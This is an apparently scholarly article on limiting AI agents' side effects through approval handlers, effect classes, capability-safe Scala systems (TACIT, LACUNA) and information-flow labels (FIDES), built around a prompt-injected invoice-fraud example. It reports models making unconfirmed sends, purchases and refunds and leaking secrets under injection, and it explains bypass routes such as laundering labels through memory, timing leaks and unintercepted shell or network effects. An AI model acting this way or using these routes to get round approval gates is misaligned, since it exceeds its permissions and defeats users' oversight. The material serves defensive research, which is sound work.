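The scratch file in lines 3 to 6 then passes. Suppose the harness creates a new folder for it that only this session can open. Nothing outside could reach the folder beforehand, and the code returns a total, which is a number and not a way to open the file. The three scratch effects can be dropped, leaving

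{read(mailbox), send(search company), read(web), write(drafts), write(memory)}.

Deleting the file matters more here than in Lucassen's language, where data is unreachable once no reference to it remains. On a disk, any program with the right permissions can open a file if it knows or guesses the path. Deletion keeps later sessions from finding the file, but it doesn't remove a copy that a backup service made during the task, so the folder must be private for as long as it exists.

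The memory note fails because the memory store existed before the session and later sessions can read it. Deleting the note before the session ends wouldn't change the result, because the rule applies to a whole region rather than individual entries, and another session might already have read the note.

Writing the draft is not an internal action if the boundary surrounds only the session, because colleagues can open the shared mailbox. It is internal if the boundary surrounds the whole company and no outsider has access to the mailbox. But the surrounding program must then include the colleagues' own actions, so if one of them sends the draft, the company as a whole has sent an email.

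Masking also applies only to storage, not to the information stored there. If the agent had written the supplier's new account number to the scratch file and then returned the number as the result, the file would still pass, but the number would remain in the agent's context. Any later step that used the number would have to be judged separately.

The test is too strict to decide by itself which actions need approval. It would require approval for read(mailbox), because the result depends on the mailbox, although most users would let an agent read their email. It is better suited to identifying actions that need no further review. The remaining actions may still be harmless or authorised, but the deployer has to decide that on other grounds.

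### How sharing changes the behaviour of storage

Another theory represents an effect by the operations that cause it and the equations those operations satisfy. Plotkin and John Power developed this approach, and *Handling Algebraic Effects* (Plotkin and Pretnar, 2013) builds on it. For storage, the operations are `get`, which returns the value in a cell, and `set`, which replaces it.

Each operation comes with a continuation, which is the rest of the program and takes the operation's result as input. For instance, one of Plotkin and Pretnar's examples uses `get` to read a number n from a cell, then stores n + 1 there and returns n. The continuation of `get` is the part that stores n + 1 and returns n. An agent's tool call also has a continuation, in which the harness adds the result to the prompt and queries the model again.

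The first column below gives the standard equations for a single cell that only one program uses. The other columns show what happens if an outsider can read or write the cell between two operations, assuming that an outsider who reads can see only the current value, not a log of every access.

| Equation for a private cell | An outsider can read it | An outsider can write to it |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a and then b is the same as writing b | Fails, because the outsider may act on a | Holds |
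| Reading after writing a returns a | Holds | Fails |
| Two reads in a row return the same value | Holds | Fails |
| Reading a value and writing it back changes nothing | Holds | Fails, because this may undo the outsider's change |

The first equation shows why correcting a note is not always enough. Overwriting a wrong account number in a private store would leave no trace of it, but if the store is shared, another session may already have used the wrong number to pay an invoice.

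The third equation matters for approvals. If a person checks the stored account number and the payment tool reads it again a minute later, the two reads are certain to match only if nobody else can write to the store. The payment is safer if the tool uses the exact number the person saw.

### An approval gate in five lines

An effect handler is code that intercepts a program's operations and gives each one a meaning. Ordinary error-handling code does this only for raising errors. Plotkin and Pretnar extended it to other operations, including input, output and storage. The same program can run with different handlers. According to Kammar, Lindley and Oury's *Handlers in Action*, the main advantage of this design is that it separates the list of operations a program uses from their implementation.

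An approval gate for sending messages can be written as a handler:

```
handle agent() with
  send(to, text), k →
    if approve(to, text)
      then k(deliver(to, text))
      else k("refused")
```

When the agent calls `send`, its program pauses and the handler receives the recipient, the text and the continuation k. The message has not left the machine. If the person approves, the handler delivers the message and passes the receipt to k, which resumes the program. Later calls to `send` also need approval, because the handler applies to everything that k does.

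The last line lets the agent continue after a refusal. The agent can then suggest a different message, which is useful, but it can also look for another way to send the refused one. Leaving out k would end the run instead, as error handlers usually do. Claude Code combines the two by letting the agent continue after a block but involving a person after several.

The gate doesn't make sending internal. It removes `send` from the agent's effect type but adds `approve` and `deliver`, because Plotkin and Pretnar's handlers don't intercept operations they perform themselves. Those operations go to the next handler outside, so the order of handlers matters. A logging handler records everything the agent tried to send if it gets each request before the gate does, but only what the person approved if it comes after the gate.

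Plotkin and Pretnar allow a handler to run the continuation k any number of times. This is useful in a search, where a handler can try one option, return to the same point and try another. It is dangerous if k includes a payment, because running k twice makes the payment twice. The handler can restore an earlier copy of the agent's data before the second run, but it can't restore the money in a bank account. An approval gate should therefore run each continuation at most once.

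Replaying a run after a crash can cause the same problem. Suppose the harness delivers a message but crashes before recording the delivery. If it restarts from the last saved point, it will send the message again. Reusing the person's earlier approval is also unsafe, because the model may write a different message the second time. Each approval should apply only once, and only to the exact recipient and text that the person saw.

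An idempotency key is a unique code attached to a request so that the recipient can ignore a duplicate. Jiapeng Li (2026), cited in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026), found that leading agents repeated a write in 56% to 74% of cases where the first attempt was still in progress or the request had arrived twice. Where Li tested idempotency keys, they cut the rate of repeats from 28% to 4%.

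Handlers can also break the equations for storage. If a handler asks for approval every time the agent calls `set`, two writes in a row produce two prompts, so they are no longer equivalent to one. Plotkin and Pretnar show that it may be impossible in general for a program to decide whether a handler respects the equations. Whoever writes the harness therefore has to make sure the handler respects the equations, or avoid relying on them.

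### Handlers for scripts that call language models

*Composable Effect Handling for Programming LLM-integrated Scripts* (Wang, 2025) applies effect handlers to scripts that call language models. In these scripts, asking a model for text, printing, and waiting for a result are all operations. A programmer can replace the handler for model calls with one that returns recorded answers, and so test the script without changing it or querying a model.

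Wang tested the method on a puzzle in which a program must combine four numbers to make 24. The script repeatedly called a model to extend and score several partial solutions. It finished about ten times faster with a handler that ran independent model calls in parallel than with one that ran them one by one.

Running calls in parallel can change the order of visible effects, such as printed messages, so Wang wrote another handler that lets the model calls finish in any order but prints the results in the original order. An agent's harness could similarly run several searches at once while still presenting approval requests in a sensible order.

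Wang didn't test approval gates, and a programmer wrote each script's steps in advance. In an agent, the model chooses the operations. A handler can intercept them equally well, but the programmer can't check them beforehand by reading a script.

### EffectWorld

Kovalenko and Redchych gave agents' tools something close to effect types. Their test environment, EffectWorld, simulates an office assistant with 18 tools for email, contacts, a calendar and tasks. Each tool has one of four effect classes, and each class implies a rule for the agent.

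| Class | What the tool does | Example | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure | Computes a result from its arguments | Turn "next Friday" into a date | Don't call it if the answer is already available |
| Read | Looks at data without changing it | List emails | Don't repeat it unless something has changed the data |
| Write | Makes a change that someone can correct later | Move an event | Read the data first |
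| Destructive | Makes a change that nobody can take back | Send an email | Propose it and wait for the user's confirmation |

An action's consequences, not its effect on stored data, determine which of the last two classes it belongs to. Sending an email only adds a message to a mailbox, but it counts as destructive because the recipient's reading it can't be undone. Payments are destructive for a similar reason, though MCP's `destructiveHint` could miss them.

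Each tool also declares whether repeating a call has any further effect. It has a footprint, which lists the data it reads and writes and serves the same purpose as Lucassen's regions. The footprint of a tool that updates a calendar event contains only that event, while the footprint of a calendar search contains all events. If an argument isn't known in advance, the footprint covers everything the argument could refer to.

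Kovalenko and Redchych call a record of an agent's actions, or trace, effect-safe if it meets three conditions:

- The user confirmed a proposal before every destructive call.
- The agent never repeated a write that has a further effect when repeated.
- The agent read the relevant data before every write.

Ordinary software can check this by replaying the calls in the simulated office, without asking people or another model to judge them.

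Qwen3-4B, the model studied most closely, is small enough to run on a laptop. Before further training, it made 94 unconfirmed destructive calls in 498 office tasks. It asked for confirmation before about two-thirds of deletions but rarely before sending anything, although its instructions required confirmation for any irreversible action. After training on about 6,000 good examples from the simulated office and on public examples of tool use, it completed over 99% of the tasks and made no unconfirmed destructive calls.

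The trained models' tendency to ask for confirmation didn't carry over well to other tools. Kovalenko and Redchych also tested the models in an online shop whose 17 tools had not appeared in the office training. The original model made 7 unconfirmed purchases, cancellations or refunds in 547 tasks. Two versions trained on the office examples made 24 and 37, even though they completed more of the shop tasks. The trained models seem to have learned to ask before using particular tools rather than before irreversible actions in general.

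One explanation is that the models never saw the effect classes, only each tool's name, description and inputs. Kovalenko and Redchych therefore trained another version with the classes written into the descriptions and some tools renamed. It made 19 unconfirmed calls instead of 24, but the reduction in violations was not statistically significant. They suggest that the training examples needed more varied tool names.

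Three other small models also made more unconfirmed calls in the shop after training, rising from 1 to 45, 2 to 6 and 2 to 39. These increases are harder to interpret, because the untrained models completed only 8% to 14% of the shop tasks and may seldom have reached the payment step. Qwen3-4B completed 74% before training, so its increase is better evidence that training made it less likely to request confirmation. None of the models had more than 4 billion parameters, and much larger ones may generalise better.

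A handler would have caught all these calls if the tools' classes had been declared correctly. It would pause a destructive call whether or not the model had learned to ask for approval, and a new shop tool would need only a correct declaration to be covered.

The invoice fraud, however, could produce two effect-safe traces. In the first session, the agent reads the supplier's entry in memory and replaces the account number. This counts as a write because someone can correct it later, and writes need no confirmation. A week later, the agent proposes to pay the invoice and the user agrees. The payment satisfies the rule for destructive calls, although the user never checked the account number. EffectWorld's simulated user has a similar weakness, because it confirms any proposal it recognises, even one for the wrong event or person.

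### Effects without a name

A handler can intercept only the operations that programmers have named. If a tool's code opens a network connection directly, without calling `send`, the gate in the example above never runs. (Capability-safe languages address this by giving code no access to the network unless it receives a value that permits it.)

A shell command raises a different problem because this single operation can run almost any program. It can list a folder, delete a disk's contents or send an email, and in each case the harness receives a call such as `run(text)`. Launchbury and Peyton Jones's version of Haskell had a similar operation, `ccall`, which could call any C procedure. The compiler checked the types of the call's inputs and outputs, but for effects it recorded only that the call might affect the real world.

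The safe choice is to assume that a shell command may have every possible effect, but then the agent must ask for approval even to list a folder. A harness can instead try to recognise harmless commands. This is difficult in general because a command can run a script that runs other programs. Dedicated tools for common jobs, such as reading a file or running a search, reduce the need for the shell and have more informative types.

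A client can't infer an effect type for a tool on someone else's server, because it doesn't have the code that runs there. The harness can still assign every remote call an effect that the call is certain to have, such as send(server), with the arguments as the data sent. By the masking rule, a remote call is then internal only if the server's operator is inside the boundary.

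## How do capability-safe languages stop hidden effects?

An approval gate misses any effect that a tool's code causes without using an operation the gate can intercept. Most programming languages make this easy. As Mettler, Wagner and Close point out in *Joe-E* (2010), any Java code can write to any file that the Java runtime can reach. Programmers call this access ambient authority, because any running code has it without being granted it.

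In a capability-safe language, code starts with no access to files, the network or anything else outside itself. In *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trace the idea to Dennis and Van Horn, who in 1966 proposed unforgeable tokens for access to a computer's resources. Miller's 2006 doctoral thesis refined it into the object-capability model, in which code can affect an object only if it holds a reference to it. Code gets a reference by creating the object or by being passed the reference by other code that already has one, so it can't open a file just by knowing the file's name.

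The weather tool was able to secretly save the user's city and report it to an analytics service because nothing limited its code to fetching the weather. In a capability-safe language, the harness could give the tool only a connection to the weather service. The tool would still send that service the city's name, but it could not reach the analytics service or the user's profile.

### Judging code by what it receives

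When capabilities are the only source of effects, anyone can work out the most that a piece of code might do from what it receives. If the code e receives the capabilities c₁, …, cₙ, then

effects(e) ⊆ effects(c₁) ∪ … ∪ effects(cₙ).

Suppose a company downloads a logging library whose code it can't inspect. If the company passes the library the log file itself, the library might erase the log. If the company passes only a function that adds a line, the library can only add lines. Effect types also provide such a limit, but they need annotations or analysis of the library's own code. In a capability-safe language, only the capabilities need to be described.

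The limit has to include capabilities that a function receives after a program creates it. For example, a function may hold no capabilities at first, but accept a file as an argument and write to it.

Code that never receives a capability can have no effects, so it is pure. Finifter, Mettler and colleagues (2008) named this kind of checkable purity in *Verifiable functional purity in java*. For example, Joe-E, a restricted version of Java, removes features that let code bypass the rules, allows only unchangeable data in global variables, and offers only a safe part of Java's standard library.

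Mettler and colleagues give the example of an image viewer that downloads plug-ins for new file formats. Each plug-in has one method, which takes the bytes of a file and returns the colours of its pixels. Joe-E requires the plug-in to be immutable, so it can't keep data from one image when it decodes the next. Since the plug-in receives only bytes, it has no access to files or the network. A malicious plug-in could return the wrong picture but couldn't send the picture to anyone. A reviewer can tell this from the interface, without reading the rest of the plug-in's code.

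A pure plug-in can still cause harm elsewhere if it returns the wrong result. For example, one that reads account numbers from scanned invoices could return a fraudster's number.

Gordon (2020), in *Designing with Static Capabilities and Effects*, argues that judging code only by the capabilities it receives has limitations. Code that just passes a file to another function gets the same limit as code that overwrites the file. Functions that carry capabilities inside them are also a problem, because a function that saves text to a particular file needs a reference to that file even if the caller supplies only the text. *Scoped Capabilities for Polymorphic Effects* (2022) therefore recommends using types to track the capabilities that functions have captured.

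### How TACIT checks an agent's program

TACIT, a system by Odersky and colleagues, does this tracking with an experimental feature of the programming language Scala 3. The agent writes a short Scala program that uses its tools, instead of calling them one by one, and sends the program to TACIT. TACIT is an MCP server, so existing agents can connect to it without modification. The Scala compiler checks the program, and TACIT runs it only if it passes.

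The type of each value includes a capture set, which lists the capabilities the value may use. For functions that take text and return nothing, the notation is:

| Type | What the function may use |
|---|---|
| `String -> Unit` | No capabilities, so it is pure |
| `String ->{notes} Unit` | Only the capability `notes` |
| `String => Unit` | Any capabilities |

TACIT compiles the agent's code in "safe mode", which forbids features that could remove a capability from a type, such as unchecked conversions between types.

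To protect sensitive data, TACIT puts it in a wrapper called `Classified`. The agent's program can't take the data out. It can only give the wrapper's `map` method a function, which `map` applies to the data inside, and the result stays in a wrapper too. `map` accepts only pure functions. The following program, written for the invoice example, would pass the compiler's check:

```
requestFileSystem("/invoices") {
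  val bill  = readClassified("/invoices/disputed.txt")
  val total = bill.map(text => addUp(text))
  println(total)
}
```

Here `addUp` is a pure function that finds the amounts in the text and adds them. The `println` command displays the total on the user's screen, but the agent receives only `Classified(****)`, so it doesn't learn the total.

The compiler would reject this program:

```
requestFileSystem("/invoices") {
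  val bill  = readClassified("/invoices/disputed.txt")
  val notes = access("/invoices/notes.txt")
  bill.map(text => notes.write(text))
}
```

The function in the fourth line has the type `String ->{notes} Unit` because it uses the notes file, but `map` accepts only functions with an empty capture set. TACIT would run none of the program, and the agent would get an error message identifying `notes` as the problem. Odersky and colleagues recorded errors like this when agents tried to print an access key or copy confidential text into a file.

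Access to the folder lasts only until the end of the block, the code between the braces. If the agent's program tries to return a function that would read a file later, the compiler rejects the program. The function's type would have to include the folder's capability, which doesn't exist outside the block. Haskell's `runST` similarly keeps references to private storage from escaping. But ordinary text can leave the block, so the agent can read a file that isn't classified and keep the contents after its access to the folder ends.

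Some tasks, such as summarising a contract, need a language model to read the sensitive text. TACIT can send the text to a separate model that the user trusts, for example one on the user's own machine. The summary comes back in a wrapper that keeps it from the cloud-hosted model running the agent.

### TACIT's results

Odersky and colleagues tested whether agents would leak secrets from a software project that contained access keys and confidential documents. They paired each of 12 ordinary tasks with each of 10 prompt injections, for 120 trials. In another 11 trials, the user asked for the secrets directly or pretended to have the authority to see them.

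| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax M2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Leaks with wrapped secrets | 0 of 131 | 0 of 131 |
| Leaks with unwrapped secrets | 2 of 131 | 11 of 131 |
| Ordinary tasks completed with wrapped secrets | 99.2% | 90.0% |
| Ordinary tasks completed with unwrapped secrets | 83.3% | 88.3% |

Most of the leaks happened when the user asked for the secrets, and only three came from injections. Claude's lower completion rate without wrappers may be an artefact of the test, because Claude often ran out of time or stopped to warn the user about an injection.

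Under the type rules, no leaks should occur, so these trials mainly test whether TACIT implements the rules correctly. Computer-checked proofs exist for the underlying type system, but Odersky and colleagues had not yet proved that safe mode provides all of its intended guarantees.

The researchers also measured whether writing Scala made agents less capable. On τ²-bench, a simulation of customer service for an airline and a shop, three models scored between 0.8 and 3.7 percentage points higher with TACIT than with ordinary tool calls. On SWE-bench Lite, where agents fix real software bugs, MiniMax's score fell from 43.3% to 41.7%. At most 8% of the programs in the customer service tests had to be retried because of a compiler error.

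These results show that models can write typed Scala, but they are weaker evidence of how well agents work with restricted permissions. In the customer service tests, the published signature of a tool such as `cancelReservation` includes a reservation number but no capability.

TACIT's results on AgentDojo, a prompt injection benchmark, are more mixed. Only one of 1,926 attacks counted as successful, and it only led the agent to quote a hotel review containing the attacker's recommendation. But with OpenAI's o4-mini-high, TACIT completed 53% of office tasks and 48% of Slack tasks, while CaMeL, a rival system that tracks data while a program runs, completed 81% and 69%. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, TACIT was closer to CaMeL on these tasks and did far better on travel, where CaMeL completed only 1.4%. Odersky and colleagues describe the two systems' scores as comparable, which seems generous for o4-mini-high.

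### What LACUNA changes

*LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a later project from the same university, puts the model's work inside a larger program. A programmer writes a call such as `agent[Int]("add up the invoice")`, where `Int` means the answer must be a whole number. When the program reaches this call, the model writes code to produce the answer, and the compiler checks that code as if the programmer had typed it there.

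The model's code can use only the variables and functions available where the program calls `agent`, so the programmer controls the code's permissions by choosing where to put that call. If an invoice file is available there but no email capability is, the model can read the invoice but can't email it. The model's code can itself call `agent`, and the compiler checks those calls in the same way. If one of them is inside `map`, a trusted local model can write new code after reading a classified document, whereas in TACIT the agent has to choose the function before anyone has seen the contents.

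Like TACIT, LACUNA accepts or rejects each piece of code as a whole. In one of Zhao and colleagues' examples, the model's code subtracts 50 from a balance of 100 and then returns text where the program requires a number. The compiler rejects the code, so the balance stays at 100. A Python program would typically subtract the money before reaching the mistake. However, code that the compiler accepts can still crash partway through.

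LACUNA also reduced performance more than TACIT did. On τ²-bench, DeepSeek V4 Flash completed 76% of 392 tasks, compared with 90% using ordinary tool calls, although the paper's summary calls this "on par". Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite completed 29%, compared with 33%. In one group of telecom tasks, the compiler rejected 89% of Gemini's code. Both models are small and cheap, and Zhao and colleagues tested them with reasoning turned off, so stronger models may lose less.

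On AgentDojo, attacks succeeded in 7 of 949 trials with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1 of 949 with o4-mini-high. Zhao and colleagues note that LACUNA doesn't stop an attacker from getting the model to misuse a capability it needs for its task.

### Effects the compiler misses

A program can leak a secret by putting it in an error message. TACIT therefore uses Scala's standard `Try` type to catch errors at runtime and turn them into ordinary values, which it can wrap like other data. Until recently, the compiler treated the result of `Try` as pure, although using it can trigger the stored error again. Pham, Bračevac and colleagues (2026) fixed this in *Classifying Capabilities (Extended Version)* by letting types distinguish between kinds of capability, so that `Try` keeps only those involved in errors and similar jumps in control flow. With this and other changes, the compiler now tracks capabilities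 in 82% of Scala's standard library, up from 67%.

Timing is harder to control, and TACIT doesn't try to prevent leaks through it. A pure function could take longer whenever a secret contains a certain digit, and an agent that measured the delay would learn one bit. A 16-digit account number contains about 53 bits (log₂ 10¹⁶), so a malicious agent could in principle recover it by running 54 such programs.

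Library authors can mark code with `@assumeSafe`, which exempts it from safe mode's restrictions. Odersky and colleagues give the example of a function that saves its answers to avoid recalculating them. Saving the answers is a side effect, but it is harmless if recalculating them would always give the same results. The compiler relies on the author to check this, much as an MCP client relies on a server's read-only hint. Reviewers then have to check only the marked code, not everything the agent writes.

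External commands run outside Scala, so the compiler can't check what they do. TACIT lets a program run only commands from a list, but its documentation uses `python` as an example, and a Python program can do almost anything the user's account allows. Odersky and colleagues recommend restricting the list to safe commands such as `git diff` and `sbt`. Even `sbt` is a questionable choice. It is a build tool, so an agent that can edit the project's files can choose what `sbt` runs.

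TACIT treats its separate language model as a pure function from text to text, so the agent's program can call it from inside `map`. The function's type doesn't show whether the model service saves the text it receives or uses it in later answers, so whoever runs the harness has to make sure it does neither. They can plausibly do this for a model on the user's own machine, but sending the text to another company is an external action regardless of the function's type.

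The people who connect tools to TACIT may also leave an effect out of a tool's type. In the AgentDojo tests, the payment function's type doesn't mention a capability, and the agent's instructions include a warning that side effects inside `map` happen immediately. This suggests that the agent could make payments from inside a function that the compiler treated as pure. The tests may have required this, since an agent that can't see the contents of a bill has few other ways to pay it. Still, the compiler's guarantee depends on every tool having an accurate type.

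### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into misusing its legitimate authority. The agent that pays the invoice into the wrong account is an example. A capability check would allow that payment because the agent has permission to make payments.

It would also have let through the hidden copies sent by the postmark-mcp package, which was deliberately malicious. An email tool needs a capability for sending email, and the same capability lets it add an extra recipient. A narrower capability, limited to sending a single message to a single address, would have stopped the copies.

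Pham and colleagues' system makes it easier to lend out only part of a capability. A program can let other code read a file without letting it change the file, or use a database transaction (a group of changes that take effect together) without letting it commit or cancel the transaction. Pham and colleagues reproduced 59 restrictions on effects that other researchers had collected from real software, including the one on transactions. An email system could similarly let an agent write and edit a draft without letting it send the draft.

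None of this prevents the invoice fraud if the payment function accepts any account number as text. Mettler and colleagues describe a currency system for an online game in which code can create money only if it holds a particular `Currency` object, which it can't make from text or numbers. A company could similarly require a `Payee` object for each payment and let only its supplier verification process create one. The agent could pay verified suppliers but couldn't turn an account number from an email or a memory note into a `Payee`. The note about the new account would be harmless unless someone verified the account by mistake.

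### Approving capabilities instead of calls

Capabilities let a person approve access once, before the agent uses it, instead of approving each call. For the invoice task, the user could let the agent read the supplier's emails and edit one draft until the task ends. The agent could then reread the emails and revise the draft dozens of times without asking again. In TACIT, a harness could ask for approval when the agent's program requests access to a folder, a website or a command, because the request specifies what the program would access. Odersky and colleagues think tracking capabilities could reduce approval prompts, but they haven't tested this with users.

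The disadvantage is that the person approves actions the agent hasn't chosen yet. TACIT's network capability, for example, lets a program fetch pages from an approved site and send data to it. A user who lets the agent read the supplier's terms and conditions would also let it submit the company's notes on the dispute through a form on the same website. Separate capabilities for fetching and sending would help, although a fetch can also send data in the page's address. Very narrow capabilities would eventually bring back the constant prompts.

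Someone also has to write a typed wrapper for every tool. TACIT's shared library has about 1,000 lines of Scala. The airline and shop tools each needed a few hundred more lines, about the same length as the tool descriptions those lines replaced. Agents can help write the wrappers, but a person who understands the system has to review them.

For a payment system, that work seems worthwhile, since preventing one fraud could save the company 48,000 euros. A company could start by requiring `Payee` objects for payments and leave its other tools as they are. A person would then need to verify each new supplier or change of account, but routine payments to verified accounts could go through without human approval, perhaps up to a fixed amount.

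## How can tracking information flow decide which actions need approval?

A `Payee` object controls which accounts an agent can pay, but for many tools the risk depends on what the agent has already read. If the agent searches the web for "late delivery clause" at the start of the invoice task, the query can contain only what the user told it. After the agent reads the supplier's email, a query may reveal details of the dispute or include words the supplier chose. The tool, its effects and the capability it needs are the same in both cases.

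Information-flow control classifies a call by which data influenced it and who will be able to see the result, rather than by what the call does. To track this, the harness labels data and updates the labels whenever the agent combines data or passes it on.

### Denning's lattice of labels

Denning's *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976) gives every file, variable and user a security class, or label. In today's notation, A ⊑ B means data labelled A may flow to a place labelled B. Anything computed from data labelled A and data labelled B gets the combined label A ⊔ B.

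The simplest version has two labels, L for public data and H for secret data, with L ⊑ H. A program may copy public data into a secret file but not the reverse, and a mixture of the two is secret (L ⊔ H = H). Labels can also be sets. In one of Denning's examples, combined medical and financial information may flow only into files cleared for both.

Denning showed that, under modest assumptions, such labels form a lattice, meaning that any two labels have a single lowest label above both. The assumptions mostly rule out loopholes. If a program may copy a to b and then b to c, it must be allowed to copy a straight to c, because it can do so in two steps anyway. Similarly, a program that may write a + b to a file must be allowed to write a, since it could set b to zero. Giving a result the lowest label above those of its inputs restricts it no more than the inputs require.

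Trust works the same way, with the labels T (trusted) and U (untrusted), where T ⊑ U. Trusted text may go into an untrusted document, but untrusted text must not go where the harness requires trusted text. A mixture of the two is untrusted.

Researchers often label an agent's data with both a trust level and a list of permitted readers. The supplier's email is untrusted, and both the company and the supplier may read it. An internal memo about the dispute is trusted, and only the company may read it. A summary of both is untrusted, and it is restricted to the company because only the company may read both sources.

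### A leak that copies nothing

Suppose `secret` is either 0 or 1 and anyone may read `public`:

```
public = 0
if secret == 1: public = 1
```

`public` always ends up equal to `secret`, even though no line copies one into the other. Denning calls this an implicit flow, as opposed to the explicit flow of an ordinary copy. When `secret` is 0, the assignment in the second line never runs, but the unchanged value of `public` still reveals the secret.

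Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, gave a general condition that rules out such leaks, called noninterference. They described a system as a machine that receives commands from several users and produces outputs. A group of users doesn't interfere with an observer if the observer would get the same output with all of the group's commands removed. For every sequence of commands w,

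output(w) = output(purge(w)),

where purge deletes the group's commands. The corresponding condition for a program P is

if s₁ ≈ s₂, then P(s₁) ≈ P(s₂),

where s₁ and s₂ are two sets of starting values, and ≈ means that all public variables have the same values. The two-line program fails. Two starts that differ only in `secret` give different final values of `public`.

In 1996 Volpano, Smith and Irvine turned checks like Denning's into typing rules and proved that programs that follow the rules satisfy noninterference. Let e : τ mean that the expression e uses only data labelled τ or lower, and let c : τ cmd mean that the command c writes only to variables labelled τ or higher. The rules for assignments and branches are

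if e : τ and x has the label τ, then (x := e) : τ cmd;

if e : τ, c₁ : τ cmd and c₂ : τ cmd, then (if e then c₁ else c₂) : τ cmd.

A compiler may treat an expression as more secret than it is, or a command as writing to a lower level than it does, but not the reverse. In the example, the condition `secret == 1` has the label H, while the assignment to `public` has the type L cmd. The branch rule requires both to have the same label, and the compiler can't lower the condition's label or raise the assignment's, so it rejects the program.

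The proof compares only runs that finish, so a program that loops forever when `secret` is 1 and stops when it is 0 still passes, even though it reveals the secret to anyone who waits. The proof also excludes timing, as Denning's model did. Denning pointed out another leak that applies to any gate that works while a program runs. If a program attempts a forbidden operation only when the secret is 1, its owner can learn the secret from the record of blocked operations.

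Labels that change during a run have a further weakness, which Denning illustrates with a program by Fenton:

```
b = c = false
if not a: c = true
if not c: b = true
```

Here a is secret, and a variable becomes secret when the program assigns to it inside a branch that depends on secret data. If a is true, the second line does nothing, so c stays false and public, and the third line sets b to true. If a is false, c becomes true and secret, so the third line does nothing and b stays false. In both cases b equals a but is labelled public. Denning had the compiler find every variable that either branch could change and raise its label, even when that branch doesn't run. No compiler can do this for an agent, because nobody can list the calls a language model would have made if an email had been different.

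### The planning loop of FIDES

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, applied labels to agents in a system called FIDES. Its starting point is an ordinary agent loop with labels added:

1. The user's request enters the message history with a label, usually trusted and public.
2. The harness sends the history to the model. It gives the reply the combined label of everything in the history, since it can't tell which parts the model used.
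3. If the reply is a tool call, the call and its arguments take on that label.
4. The harness checks the call against a policy and runs it only if it passes.
5. The harness labels the tool's result with the combined label of the call, its arguments and the data the tool read. Anything the tool wrote gets the same label.
6. The result joins the history, the history's label rises if necessary, and the loop starts again.

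Costa and colleagues describe two basic policies. A consequential call, such as a payment, may run only if the call and its arguments are trusted. A call that sends data may run only if every recipient is permitted to read that data. Because step 6 can raise the history's label, a payment that would be allowed before the agent reads an email may be blocked afterwards.

FIDES avoids raising the label when it can. If a tool returns untrusted text, FIDES stores the text in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name, such as `#read_emails_0`. The model can pass the variable to another tool without seeing its contents, much as TACIT's programs handle a `Classified` value. If the task requires a summary, a separate model with no tools reads the text and puts its answer in another variable.

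Some tasks can't proceed this way because the next step depends on what the text says. For example, an agent may need to create a calendar entry only if an email asks for a meeting. FIDES can have the separate model answer yes or no to whether it does, then show the main model the answer. A yes or no is too short to carry an instruction, so a deployer may decide to allow consequential calls afterward. The agent can also open the whole variable, but this makes the agent's history untrusted.

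Costa and colleagues tested these designs on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The completion rates below are plain averages over AgentDojo's four sets of tasks.

| | Successful attacks | Tasks completed when not under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 152 | 84% |
| Ordinary agent with labels and checks | 0 | 42% |
| FIDES with checks | 0 | 50% |

With the stronger model o1, FIDES's lead over the ordinary agent with checks grew from 8 to 16 percentage points. Many of the remaining failures were intended. For example, several banking tasks require the agent to follow the instructions in a file, which the policy forbids if the file is untrusted.

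The counts of zero successful attacks depend on two choices. Costa and colleagues labelled a type of data untrusted if at least one of AgentDojo's attacks used it, so the labels fitted the attacks better than a deployer's guesses would. They also didn't count attacks that led to messages the policies allowed, or attacks that only altered a text the agent passed on, which is enough for invoice fraud.

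FIDES also guarantees only explicit secrecy, which is weaker than noninterference. Explicit secrecy restricts direct flows of data but not what an observer can infer from which tools the agent calls, the order of the calls, their timing, or the size of network packets. Costa and colleagues considered full noninterference too strict because it would essentially forbid any publicly visible action after the agent had read anything secret.

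### The invoice with labels

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) uses a slightly looser rule for calls that send data. Such a call may run if the context is trusted or if every recipient is a permitted reader. The table applies this rule to the invoice task, with the boundary around the company. It assumes that the user's request is trusted and may be read only within the company, and that the agent reads each text directly.

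| Step | Label of the context before the step | What the rule requires | Approval needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the email | Trusted, company only | Nothing, since the mailbox is inside the company | No |
| Search the web | Untrusted, company only | A trusted context, or a search company that may read the data | **Yes** |
| Save the draft | Untrusted, company only | Colleagues who may read the data | No |
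| Write the account to memory | Untrusted, company only | A store that keeps the label with the note | No |
| Load the note a week later | Trusted, company only | Nothing | No |
| Pay the invoice | Untrusted, company only | A trusted context and a trusted account number | **Yes** |

The search wouldn't have needed approval if the agent had run it before opening the email. The payment needs approval because the note's label carries over into the new session. If the user later asked the agent to send the draft, that would need approval too, because the supplier isn't allowed to read everything that went into it.

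If the memory tool drops the label, the account number comes back as trusted and the payment goes through. *RTBAS* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the same gap in a messaging service. If one tool can send private data in a message and another returns sent messages labeled as public, an agent can "launder" a secret by sending it to the user and reading it back.

Hiding the account number in a variable could also let the payment through. The context would stay trusted and only the number would be untrusted, so the policy would have to check that argument separately. FIDES can do this, but the policies in Costa and colleagues' tests didn't check arguments.

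Labels also don't show whether an action can be undone or whether the agent understood the request. An agent that deletes every file because the user wrote "clean up my desktop" is acting on trusted text and sending nothing out, so both policies would allow the deletion. Kolluri and colleagues say that information-flow checks can replace approval as a defence against attacks but not as a check on the model's mistakes.

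### Releasing data and vouching for it

Approving the search in the table is a declassification, because it lets the search company receive data that it otherwise couldn't. The user can judge it by reading the query. A user who approves the payment is vouching for untrusted data, which researchers call endorsement. Nothing in the prompt can prove that the account belongs to the supplier, so the user needs outside evidence, such as a phone call. If the prompt offers only "allow" and "deny", the user can't tell from it that the payment needs a different kind of check.

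Endorsement can reduce the number of approvals needed. In an example from Kolluri and colleagues, an email contains ten tasks for the agent. A person can approve ten separate calls, or endorse the email once and let the agent carry out all ten. But an endorsement covers everything in the text. Someone who endorses the supplier's email because it quotes the disputed clause correctly has also endorsed the new bank account. Endorsing individual fields would be safer.

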